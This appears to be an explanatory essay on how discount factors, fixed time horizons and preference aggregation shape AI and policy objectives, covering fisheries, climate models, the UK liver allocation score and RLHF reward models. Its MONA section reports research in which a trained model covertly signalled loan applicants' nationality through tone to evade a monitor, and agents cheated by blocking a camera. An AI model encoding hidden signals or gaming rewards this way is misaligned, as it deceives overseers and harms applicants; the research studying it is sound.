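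The discount factor can also represent the chance that the run ends. A discounted return equals the expected undiscounted return if every step has the same probability, 1 − γ, of ending the run for reasons outside the agent's control. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that this interpretation can be inaccurate when the agent's actions affect when the run ends.

Suppose an AI system manages a fishery that feeds a town. It can take the whole stock now, for 100 units of welfare this year and nothing afterwards, or fish sustainably, for 3 units a year forever. With an annual discount factor of γ, the sustainable policy is worth 3/(1 − γ).

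| Discount factor | Take everything now | Fish sustainably | Rounds that guarantee cutting the error to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 30 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 300 | 459 |

An engineer who finds training slow and erratic at a discount factor of 0.99 might lower it to 0.95. Training would then need about a fifth as many rounds, but the system would empty the sea. The ranking changes at 0.97, which depends on the fish and not on the software.

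*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports the same kind of switch in a simulated agent. With a discount factor of 0.4 or less, the agent took a steady reward of 4 and finished with a total reward of 792. With a factor of 0.6 or more, it followed the far-sighted policy and finished with 33,000. At 0.5, it moved erratically between the two.

The best policy stops changing once the discount factor exceeds a value that Dewanto and Gallagher call "critical". This value was about 0.83 in one navigation task, but it differs between tasks and is hard to work out even when the rules of the task are known. They also note that researchers usually judge a trained agent by its undiscounted total, which may not be the quantity the agent optimises.

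### Average reward and what it ignores

A designer can avoid the discount factor by maximising the long-run average reward per step, which is an average over time, not over people. The sustainable policy scores 3 and taking everything scores 0, because 100 units averaged over an endless future is zero. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) describe this as a way to avoid a potentially artificial discount factor, but warn that small changes in behaviour can make the average jump, which makes learning harder.

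The moral drawback of the long-run average is that no finite stretch of good or bad welfare affects it. Suppose a third policy causes a famine in which the town's welfare is −100 a year for 50 years, after which it is 3 a year forever. The policy's long-run average is 3, the same as fishing sustainably from the start. Chichilnisky calls this opposite fault "dictatorship of the future". It also appears in ordinary reinforcement learning. If an episode ends in a state with no further reward, every policy has a long-run average of zero.

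Engineers can break such ties by looking for a policy that is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. This is called Blackwell optimality, after the mathematician David Blackwell. It ranks the famine below sustainable fishing, since the famine loses 5,150 units and brings no later gain. But if the famine led to 3.001 units a year instead of 3, Blackwell optimality would rank the famine higher, although the extra 0.001 a year would take more than five million years to make up the loss.

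Chichilnisky's own proposal adds a discounted sum to a term for the very long run, so that neither the present nor the future alone determines the ranking. But if the town could overfish for a while and still return to the same long-run catch, each further year of overfishing would raise the discounted sum and leave the long-run term unchanged, so there would be no best year to stop.

*Welfarist Control Design* (2026) applies welfare economics to automated control. It still lists the choice between discounted and undiscounted objectives as a subject for research, along with rules that depend only on the worst moment.

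### Climate and economic models

Climate policy shows how much the discount rate can affect people, because the costs of cutting emissions come decades before most of the benefits. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, stresses that researchers choose the rate. The economist Nicholas Stern chose a fairly low rate and recommended deep, rapid cuts, while William Nordhaus chose a higher one and recommended moderate, slow cuts.

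*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) calculates the total cost of climate change if nobody reduces emissions. For the same emissions and warming, the cost is 0.79% of the present value of all future world output at a discount rate of 5%, and 42.02% at a rate of 1%.

Recent modelling studies test more than one rate. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses the average rate that economists recommended in a survey and, as an alternative, tests the average that philosophers recommended. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds that a higher rate generally leads to a less strict policy, though the effect is small where limits on how fast emissions can fall determine the emissions path.

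Simulations with learning agents also need a discount factor. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022) has agents negotiate for regions of the world and gives every region the same factor, because there was no consensus on what the factors should be. *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a factor of 0.999 over 35 yearly steps. The last year keeps about 97% of its weight, so the 2050 end date limits the agents' foresight far more than discounting does.

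The weights on different generations matter because a good climate policy may harm some of them. *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (2025) finds a tax that raises overall welfare by 1.6%. People who started work around 1985 lose up to 5%, while those born near 2100 gain about 4.8%. A planner who gave enough extra weight to the first group would reject the tax.

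In some simulations, the discount factor describes how patient the simulated people are, not the designer's values. The households in *Tax Credits and Household Behavior* (2024) have different factors, and the most patient one spends less at first and saves more. If a planner adds up such people's discounted welfare, the patient ones gradually get more weight relative to the others. With factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the patient person's welfare has about eight times the other's weight after 50 steps and 62 times after 100. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which the best plan departs from the long-term strategy for two steps and then follows it.

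### Discounting to shorten answers

In language-model training, the discount factor γ is usually 1, but some developers now lower it to save computing costs. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ once for every token of reasoning in order to encourage shorter answers.

The model may give up accuracy for brevity. Suppose it can be right 95% of the time with 400 tokens of reasoning or 90% of the time with 200. With a discount factor of 0.9999 per token, the longer method scores 0.91 and the shorter one 0.88. At 0.999, they score 0.64 and 0.74, so training favours the less accurate method. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of possible policies, length affects only the choice among the most accurate ones if the factor is close enough to 1.

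They therefore lowered the factor only as far as they could without losing accuracy in training. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a seven-billion-parameter model's average answer fell from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91%. When they discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy dropped by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, and the model sometimes left out required formatting or the final zeros of long numbers.

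### Deliberately short-sighted training

A low discount factor can also prevent harm. For example, the looping agents that learned by imitation would have been better off finishing their task if the factor had been below about 0.618. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) sets the factor to zero, so that training adjusts each action only according to the reward for that action.

Ignoring later rewards during training is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a high later reward that the designers would not want to give. Training then gives the agent no reason to take the early action for the sake of that reward. To keep the agent useful over longer tasks, an overseer adds to each step's reward an estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still act with foresight, but the foresight comes from the overseer's judgement and not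 from trial and error.

In one of their experiments, a discount setting changed how a trained language model treated synthetic loan applicants. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewriting. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched whether their income exceeded their spending only 70% of the time.

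With ordinary training, the reward for the final decision also shaped the rewriting. The model learned to covertly signal the nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh teacher and as a cause for concern for an English one. Its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, yet its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without information about nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply.

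With one-step training, the model received the same rewards but did not learn the code. Its score was about the highest possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference. Nobody lost a real loan, but a lender that looked only at accuracy and the monitor's reports would have chosen the model that discriminated.

An agent trained to be short-sighted will not discover a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise, such as AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised Go experts in 2016. It can still exploit a flaw in the reward for a single step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend this training method for the systems of early 2025, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

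The overseer must also judge actions before seeing their results. When the researchers based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, the model went back to signalling nationality. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied approval more closely using a simple game where an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original data, agents with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while one-step agents with perfect approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time.

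Heath then replaced the perfect approval with predictions from a trained model. The best agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. The trial runs were short, so longer training might help. Whoever supplies the approval also decides how much the future counts, so an overseer who ignores people in 2100 will train an agent that has no reason to consider them either.

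## Fixed time horizons

A fixed horizon gives welfare a weight(t) of 1 in the general formula until a set date T and 0 from then on, whereas a discount factor reduces the weight gradually. A benefit that stops at T then scores the same as an otherwise identical one that lasts decades longer. Designers often pick T because their data stop there or because a training run has to end at some point.

### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

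Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, has used a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to decide who is offered many of the country's donated livers. Previously, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre gave priority to the patients in greatest need. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from 2021, defines the score in this way:

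score = predicted survival over five years with this liver − predicted survival over five years without a transplant

Predicted survival over five years is the sum of the patient's probabilities of being alive on each day of that period. The maximum is 1,826 days, so a patient who is certain to survive all five years gets the same credit whether they would then live for one more year or for 40.

The score depends partly on the donor, so each liver produces a new ranking. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, including age and blood results, and six about the donor. The score doesn't cover emergency patients, who come first, or people with less common conditions, who receive a tenth of the livers that reach the main adult list and are ranked by waiting time. If the donor died after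 their heart stopped, rather than by brain death, a transplant centre chooses the recipient.

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals for such a system. The system could give livers to the patients most likely to die without one (need), those who would live longest after a transplant (utility), or those who would gain the most extra life (benefit). The UK score is meant to measure benefit.

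### Older patients score higher

In 2024, researchers tested how a patient's age affects the score. They took the ages and blood results of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough for the UK waiting list. The researchers combined the records with synthetic data and calculated the score's predictions.

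| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Each figure is a separate median, so the scores differ slightly from what subtraction would give. The older group's median score was nearly twice the younger group's, although both groups had a median of 56 on the standard UK measure of disease severity.

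The cap makes survival after a transplant look almost the same at every age. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of patients live for at least five years after a transplant, so the prediction for most groups comes out at around four and a half years. In the Scottish data, the predictions for the two age groups differ by only 26 days with a transplant but by 598 days without one. The score was supposed to measure benefit, but it mostly measures need, because nearly all of the gap between the groups' scores comes from how soon they would die on the waiting list.

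The cap also limits how high many younger patients can score. A patient predicted to live 861 days without a transplant can score at most 1,826 − 861 = 965, even if the operation is certain to succeed. That is well below the older group's median of 1,317.

In the model, some older patients scored high enough to expect an offer with a disease severity below 49, the minimum for the waiting list, while many younger patients needed a severity above 60. The severity measures used in the United States and by Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several European countries, favoured neither age group.

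### A patient with 25 years to gain

Suppose we know for certain that a 30-year-old would live 2.4 years without a transplant and 27.4 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live 0.7 years without one and 10.7 years with one. A transplant would give the younger patient 25 more years and the older patient 10.

| Horizon | Gain credited to the 30-year-old | Gain credited to the 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
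| 5 years | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 10 years | 7.6 | 9.3 |
| 15 years | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| 30 years | 25.0 | 10.0 |

With a five-year horizon, the 65-year-old ranks first. Doubling the horizon to ten years doesn't help, because both patients would still be alive then and the older one would keep the same 1.7-year lead. The ranking changes only when the horizon passes 12.4 years. With no horizon, even a steep discount factor of 0.9 a year would put the younger patient first, with about 6.8 discounted years to the older patient's 5.7.

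If the scheme is meant to save as many years of life as possible, the cap makes it rank these two patients in the wrong order. If it is meant to help whoever would die soonest, the order is right, but the designers could have used a simpler score.

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the cap "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients" (quoted by Narayanan and colleagues). The developers had chosen five years because data were readily available for that period but not for longer ones. Narayanan and colleagues see this as a common fault in predictive systems, where developers predict something they can measure instead of what they care about. They add that public discussion tends to focus on a formula's inputs, such as age, although the choice of what to predict often matters more for fairness.

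A Financial Times investigation made the issue widely known in November 2023. It followed Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who had learned of the score by accident. She found that her doctors could not override it and that there was no appeals process. A liver specialist in Birmingham told the newspaper that no one under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

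That claim was too strong. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 through other routes. These figures show that younger patients could reach the top of the list, but they don't show whether those patients had to wait longer or become sicker first.

### Problems that a longer horizon would not fix

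The cap doesn't explain why the model predicts that younger patients will survive so much longer without a transplant. The prediction may be partly correct, but the waiting-list data have several weaknesses. For example, few people are still waiting after two years, so there is little direct evidence about the last three years of the five-year period. When NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score, it replaced the measured survival curve with one estimated from other registries and known data.

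Patients also drop out of the waiting-list data when they receive a liver. Under the old system, doctors generally gave livers to the people in greatest need, so many patients left the data when they were most likely to die. This makes survival without a transplant look better than it is. The statisticians gave some records extra weight to correct for the bias, but this produced wide margins of error. The bias would be worse for younger patients if doctors had been quicker to transplant sick younger patients than sick older ones. The Scottish researchers say only that such biases might make the predictions less accurate.

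An arbitrary baseline caused another problem. Predicted survival varied greatly with the year a patient joined the list, and the original formula treated everyone without cancer who joined after 2012 as if they had joined in 2006. The statisticians later decided to use the most recent group of years instead.

The model also predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the list than otherwise identical patients without it. Narayanan and colleagues trace this error to using separate models for the two groups, each fitted to different people. A longer horizon would not have corrected it. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a pandemic suspension, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score.

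We can use the Scottish medians to separate the effect of the cap from that of poor waiting-list data. Suppose better data showed that the younger patient would live only 263 days without a transplant, the same as the older one. The younger patient would then score 1,573 − 263 = 1,310 and the older 1,599 − 263 = 1,336. Correcting the data would bring the younger patient almost level, but the score would still ignore every year after the fifth. Removing the cap would put the 30-year-old in the earlier example first even if the waiting-list predictions were not corrected.

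The score also counts a day of severe illness on the waiting list as equal to a healthy day after a transplant. Because the formula subtracts survival without a transplant, patients who would survive longer without one get lower priority. If each day on the list counted for half as much, the gap between the two typical patients would shrink from 624 points to 325. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes a patient who waited more than three years: "I wasn't living; I was existing." The groups asked for quality of life to be included, though Narayanan and colleagues warn that adjusting for quality can give disabled people lower priority.

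### The case for the five-year score

The main evidence for the scheme comes from people who helped design and run it. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues simulated allocating livers by need alone, by survival after a transplant alone, and by the difference between the two. They compared deaths on the waiting list and years of life under each rule, and chose the difference as the best one.

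A comparison of results before and after 2018 showed that, in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer from the time they joined the list, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. Anyone who wants to replace the score has to show that a different rule would keep these important benefits.

The score itself may not have produced the improvement. The UK began sharing livers nationally at the same time, which could have helped very ill patients in regions that previously had too few livers. Two years is also too short to show whether the livers went to the people with the most years to gain. An evaluation that ends before the five-year horizon can't detect the harm from ignoring what happens after five years.

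Later results have been mixed. The *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (NHS Blood and Transplant, October 2025) reports that 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before the change. In the periods since, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic disrupted transplants during some of this time, so the score may not have caused the worse results.

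The shortage of long-term data was a better reason for the cap at first than it is now. The original model of survival after a transplant used operations from 2006 to 2012 and records extracted in July 2014, so only patients operated on by July 2009 could have been followed for five years. For the update, the statisticians used records from April 2021, when the earliest patients could have been followed for 15 years. They could have estimated ten-year survival from operations up to April 2011, although older operations are a less reliable guide to current surgery. The estimate of survival on the waiting list is harder to extend, because most patients receive a liver, die or leave the list within a few years.

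### What has changed since 2022

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. It kept the five-year comparison. When a committee reviewed the whole scheme in 2025, the seven patient groups asked it to put more emphasis on years gained beyond the cap, because more data had become available.

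The committee proposed a different solution in its draft report. PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood, responded to the draft that September. According to the charity's *NLOS*, the committee recommended a score based on need, which could include measures of quality of life, and said age should not be used as an unadjusted variable. It also recommended an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores.

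A score based on need would remove the bias against a younger patient who is just as ill as an older one. But it still would not count the 30-year-old's 25 extra years, because need depends only on what happens without a transplant. The committee's proposal changes the goal rather than measuring the old goal over a longer period. That is reasonable if survival decades ahead is too uncertain to predict, or if people think the sickest should come first.

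The old score was still official policy in October 2025. In its *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) for December 2025 and January 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that the review was complete and that work on implementing it would follow, but it did not announce a new score. In July 2026, Mehew, Thomas and colleagues (2026) still described the Transplant Benefit Score in the present tense in *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Their paper is about a different subject, but two of them are statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant, so the score was probably still in use then.

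### Time limits in reinforcement learning

Engineers face a similar choice when they stop a training episode after a fixed number of steps. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that how to treat the limit should depend on why it exists. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as in a game that lasts five minutes. Other tasks could continue indefinitely, and engineers restart them only so that the agent practises from varied situations.

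If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left, because the best action can depend on it. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent controls a car in a slow queue and gets a reward of 1 if it reaches an exit in time. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one place 50% of the time. Overtaking does so 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. With one place to go and one step left, overtaking is better because it is more likely to reach the exit. With two steps left, it is better to stay in the queue first and overtake only if the car hasn't reached the exit. This succeeds 90% of the time. Overtaking at once succeeds 88% of the time, if a car that neither advances nor crashes can try again. An agent that can't tell how many steps are left has to act the same way in both situations.

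If the limit is only a training convenience, the agent should learn as though the task continued after it. As with emergency stops, the algorithm should credit the agent with the estimated value of the situation it has reached when time runs out. According to Pardo and colleagues, a common mistake is to treat the time limit as a real ending, such as falling or reaching a goal, after which the agent can earn no more reward.

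They demonstrated the difference on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, staying still costs nothing, and an episode ends after three steps or when the agent reaches a goal. The agent starts in a random square, and the researchers trained it in three ways.

| Training | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|
| Treats running out of time as a real ending, without knowing the time left | Heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't arrive in time |
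| Treats it as a real ending and knows the time left | Heads for the nearest goal if it can arrive in time, and otherwise stays still |
| Treats it as an interruption | Heads for the more rewarding goal |

Suppose the agent starts two moves from the smaller goal and five from the larger one. With only three steps, the smaller goal is worth 20 − 2 = 18 and the larger one is out of reach. With no limit, the larger goal is worth 50 − 5 = 45, ignoring the slight discount. The second agent is right if the task lasts three steps; otherwise the third is. The third agent learned the value of distant squares by combining estimates from many short episodes, without ever making a five-step journey in training.

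How training treats a time limit can greatly affect behaviour. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, was trained to do as well as possible in 300 steps and told how much time remained. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end, and would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. When training treated the time limit as an interruption, Hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, even though its training episodes lasted only 200 steps.

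The dive is harmless when the race really ends there. But a fixed horizon can also give an agent a reason to do things that cause damage just after it. In another example from the paper, an agent can wait in a safe state for no reward or jump into a trap. Jumping gives a reward of 1, but every later step in the trap gives a reward of -1, and the agent can't leave. If the number of steps is fixed, the best plan is to wait and jump on the last one. Similarly, a climate planner whose objective ended in 2050 could raise its score by postponing costs until 2051.

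The liver score treats a limit in the data as if it were the end of the patient's life. In the earlier example, the 30-year-old has 22.4 years to live when the five-year period ends, and the 65-year-old has 5.7. Adding these years to their capped gains of 2.6 and 4.3 years gives their full gains of 25 and 10 years. Real estimates of later survival would be much less certain, and Pardo and colleagues note that their method also needs reliable predictions. But leaving those years out is the same as estimating them at zero, which is too low for a patient who is likely to be alive when the period ends.

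### Engagement windows in recommender systems

A recommender system, which chooses the videos, songs or articles that a service shows its users, also needs an engagement window, the period during which it credits a recommendation with what users do. Suppose a podcast app can recommend either a one-off interview or the first episode of a weekly series. The interview brings an average of 40 minutes of listening on the first day and nothing later. The series brings 25 minutes on the first day, and half of those who try it then listen for 25 minutes a week for eight more weeks.

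With a one-day window, the interview scores higher, at 40 minutes to the series' 25. Over 60 days, the series scores 25 + 0.5 × 8 × 25 = 125 minutes, far more than the interview, and it stays ahead for any window of at least two weeks.

A longer window can also capture the listening lost when users leave. Suppose frequent notifications raise daily listening from 30 minutes to 33, but a fifth of users delete the app after ten days. Over one week, the notifications raise listening per user from 210 minutes to 231. Over 60 days, they lower it from 1,800 minutes to 1,650. The longer window shows this loss only if the company keeps counting the people who left. If it averages over current users alone, the notifications appear to raise listening by 10% however long the window is.

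Longer windows slow learning, because the company must wait 60 days to find out how well a recommendation did. Many other things affect what people listen to during that time. The company could train a model to predict 60-day listening from the first few days, much as Pardo and colleagues use an estimate of what lies beyond a time limit. The company would then depend on that model's accuracy, especially for new shows with little history.

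A longer window also doesn't make listening time a measure of welfare. If people stayed up every night for two months listening to a show and later regretted it, the show would rank higher under a 60-day window than under a one-day window.

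## Who is counted in preference data, and on what scale

A company that doubts whether listening time measures welfare can instead ask people which recommendations or answers they prefer. Language model developers do this when they train a reward model on human judgements. Lambert describes it as one stage of modern training, used mainly for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The method doesn't require anyone to specify a critical level or a floor, but it still needs a zero point, a scale for each rater and a list of people whose preferences count.

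### What a comparison leaves open

A rater usually sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Most reward models assume that these choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. As Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write it, with r for reward and exp for the exponential function,

probability of picking a over b = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

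Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(a)) gives

probability of picking a over b = 1 / [1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))]

How often a rater picks one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. A rater picks an answer with a reward of 2 over one with a reward of 1 about 73% of the time, and the same holds for rewards of 102 and 101. Adding a constant k to every reward therefore leaves the fit to the data unchanged, so collecting more comparisons does not help determine k. Because raters compare answers to one prompt at a time, k can even differ between prompts.

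Something in the training has to set k, the constant added to every reward. In their analysis, Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on the square of each reward. For any given set of differences between rewards, the sum of the squares is smallest when the rewards average zero, so the zero point is the average of the answers in the data. Deleting the worst answers would therefore lower the rewards of all the others.

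Like any constant added to the reward, k is harmless when each answer gets one score and is compared only with other answers to the same prompt. It matters when a system adds up scores over conversations of different lengths. Suppose a support chatbot can solve a problem in three replies that score 2 each or in ten replies that score 0.5 each. The short conversation totals 6 and the long one 5. If the reward model's zero were 1 point lower, every reply would score 1 point more, and the long conversation would win by 15 to 9.

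A fixed cut-off causes a similar problem. If an assistant sends only answers that score above 0 and passes the other questions to a person, k determines how often it does so. The same cut-off could be strict for medical questions and lax for recipes. Developers can fix the zero point by also asking raters about single answers, as *Safe RLHF* does for safety.

### Two raters with different stakes

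Comparisons also give little information about how much is at stake for each rater. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, multiply the difference in a rater's utility between two answers by a number β before putting it into the formula for choice probabilities. A high β means the rater nearly always picks the answer that is better for them. Somebody with twice as much at stake and half the β would have the same choice probabilities, so the data can't separate strong interests from decisiveness.

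Researchers who study voting often avoid this problem by assuming that each person's worst option counts as 0 and their best as 1. Suppose two raters compare three answers, and the first is nearly indifferent while the second has much at stake.

| Answer | First rater's welfare | Second rater's welfare | Sum | First, rescaled | Second, rescaled | Rescaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 52 | 50 | 102 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
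| Y | 50 | 90 | 140 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 51 | 10 | 61 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Y ranks first by summed welfare, because it gives the second rater 40 units more than X does and the first rater only 2 fewer. After rescaling, X ranks first, because the 2 units between the first rater's best and worst options now count as much as the 80 units between the second rater's.

Rescaling also sets a floor and a ceiling that nobody chose. Suppose Z would leave the second rater at −1,000 instead of 10. Z still scores 0 for that rater, so its rescaled sum does not fall. X's score rises from 0.5 to 0.96, which shrinks the second rater's preference for Y over X from 0.5 to 0.04, although neither outcome has changed. If Z were not on the list, X and Y would tie.

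There is a reasonable case for a common range, because it gives everyone the same influence, as a vote does, and limits what people can gain by exaggerating. That suits a designer who wants equal influence, but equal influence can conflict with maximising welfare.

### Preference training as an election

A developer can end up with such a scale without coding any rescaling. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters disagree and training fits one reward to all their choices, the reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers that appear equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to fit any ranking.

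They also showed that an answer's Borda count is the average of its percentile in each rater's own ranking. A percentile can't go below 0 or above 1, however much is at stake. In the example with two raters, X also has the highest Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from poorer ones. Suppose reading about it lowers the welfare of 80 richer students by 1 unit each and raises the welfare of 20 poorer students by 50 units each. Mentioning the grant raises total welfare by 920 units, but only 20% of raters prefer the answer that mentions it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The raters would make the same choices if each poorer student gained 5,000 units instead of 50.

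Borda count can also pick the wrong answer when the majority is right. Suppose 60 raters get welfare of 10, 1 and 0 from answers A, B and C, and another 40 get 0, 2 and 1.

| Answer | Average welfare | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| B | 1.4 | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| C | 0.4 | 40% and 0% | 20% |

In every pair, most raters prefer the answer with the higher average welfare. B still has the highest Borda count, because raters always prefer it to C. Deleting C from the data would put A first.

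Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a better algorithm can't solve the problem completely, because any method that uses only anonymous comparisons will rank some options differently from average utility. The two rankings agree if raters' departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer, as simple random error might. Disagreements about the Pell Grant don't meet this condition because they depend on the rater's income.

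Giving less weight to extreme preferences is sometimes an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But under Borda count, raters can still gain by misreporting their preferences, for example by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last.

Their own method learns a range of possible scores for each answer, which helps developers find answers that raters disagree about. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. One version of the new method scores each answer by the bottom of its range, so the harshest judgements decide the score, as under a worst-off rule. It scored the harmful answer higher for 13.4% of the prompts, and its accuracy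 at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

### How much welfare a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues calculated how much average utility such methods can lose. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained model delivers, in the worst case. This is a narrower meaning than the one used so far, since it takes average utility as the right goal. They assume unlimited comparisons and give every rater utilities between 0 and 1. Their central quantity is

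L = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

If each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below L. Standard preference training can have a higher distortion, but never above L² if nothing else restricts the model.

| β | How often raters pick their best option over their worst | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee (L) | Upper limit for standard training (L²) |
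|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent raters make the guarantee worse because it is harder to tell from their choices how strongly they prefer an option. The frequency of raters' mistakes indicates how much they care, but if they almost always pick the better option, a strong preference looks much like a mild one.

The proof uses a minority with much at stake and a nearly indifferent majority. Suppose β is 5 and about 20% of raters get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from all the others. The other 80% get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. Whichever two answers are compared, each then wins half the time, so comparisons from separate raters can't reveal which answer is special, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of each other answer is 0.08.

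In practice, training also keeps the model close to its starting point. This can make standard training far worse, because its worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with β and has no limit if some answers tend to appear together in comparisons. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a model whose answers win at least half the time against any permitted rival, and its distortion always stays within L.

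To see how the exponential loss arises, suppose β is 10 and 9,997 of every 10,000 raters get a utility of 0.1 from answer A, 0 from B and 1 from C. The other three get 1 from B and 0 from A and C. If nearly all comparisons are against C, A wins 0.027% of them and B wins 0.035%, because of the three raters who prefer it. The reward model therefore ranks B above A. If the starting model almost never writes C, training mainly shifts it from A to B, which has about 1/330 of A's average utility.

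This case is contrived because the responses being compared hardly resemble what the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the responses do match the model's writing. Their bounds are for worst cases, so they don't measure how much welfare people lose with existing chatbots.

The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. In the example with the 20% minority, 0.20 is about 2.5 times 0.08. Adding 1 to every utility would reduce the ratio to about 1.11, although choosing the wrong answer would still reduce utility by 0.12 units per person.

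### People who cannot give ratings

Even a method with no distortion would maximise the average utility of the people it covers, and only people alive today can rate an answer. Future people count only as far as raters care about them. Suppose a policy lowers the total welfare of people alive today by 10 units and raises that of future people by 1,000. A rater who gives future welfare 2% of the weight of present welfare will favour the policy, because the future gain counts as 20 units, but a rater who gives it 0.5% will reject the policy, because the gain counts as only 5. Babies and animals can't rate answers either, so they also depend on raters' concern.

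In a footnote to *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley worries that pooling the preferences of existing agents may commit a system to a "person-affecting" view. On such views, roughly, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody, so creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement. Whether pooling has this effect depends on the raters. If they think it is good to create happy people, a system trained on their choices may learn that too, but the raters still decide how much those people count.

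One democratic reply is that only existing people can authorise a powerful system. Future people can't vote, complain or remove a government, and anyone who claims to speak for them could use the claim to overrule those who can. This is a good reason to leave the decision with living people, but the objective they choose need not count only their own welfare. Voters can approve a pension fund for people not yet born, and they could approve an objective that gives future welfare full weight. Developers who only collect ratings of chatbot answers have not asked people whether they would approve such an objective.

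In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried something closer to a public decision by training a language model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, with six citizens for each question. The model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The citizens' profiles came from US census data and therefore represented only people already alive in one country. Another language model played the citizens, so no real citizen authorised the result.

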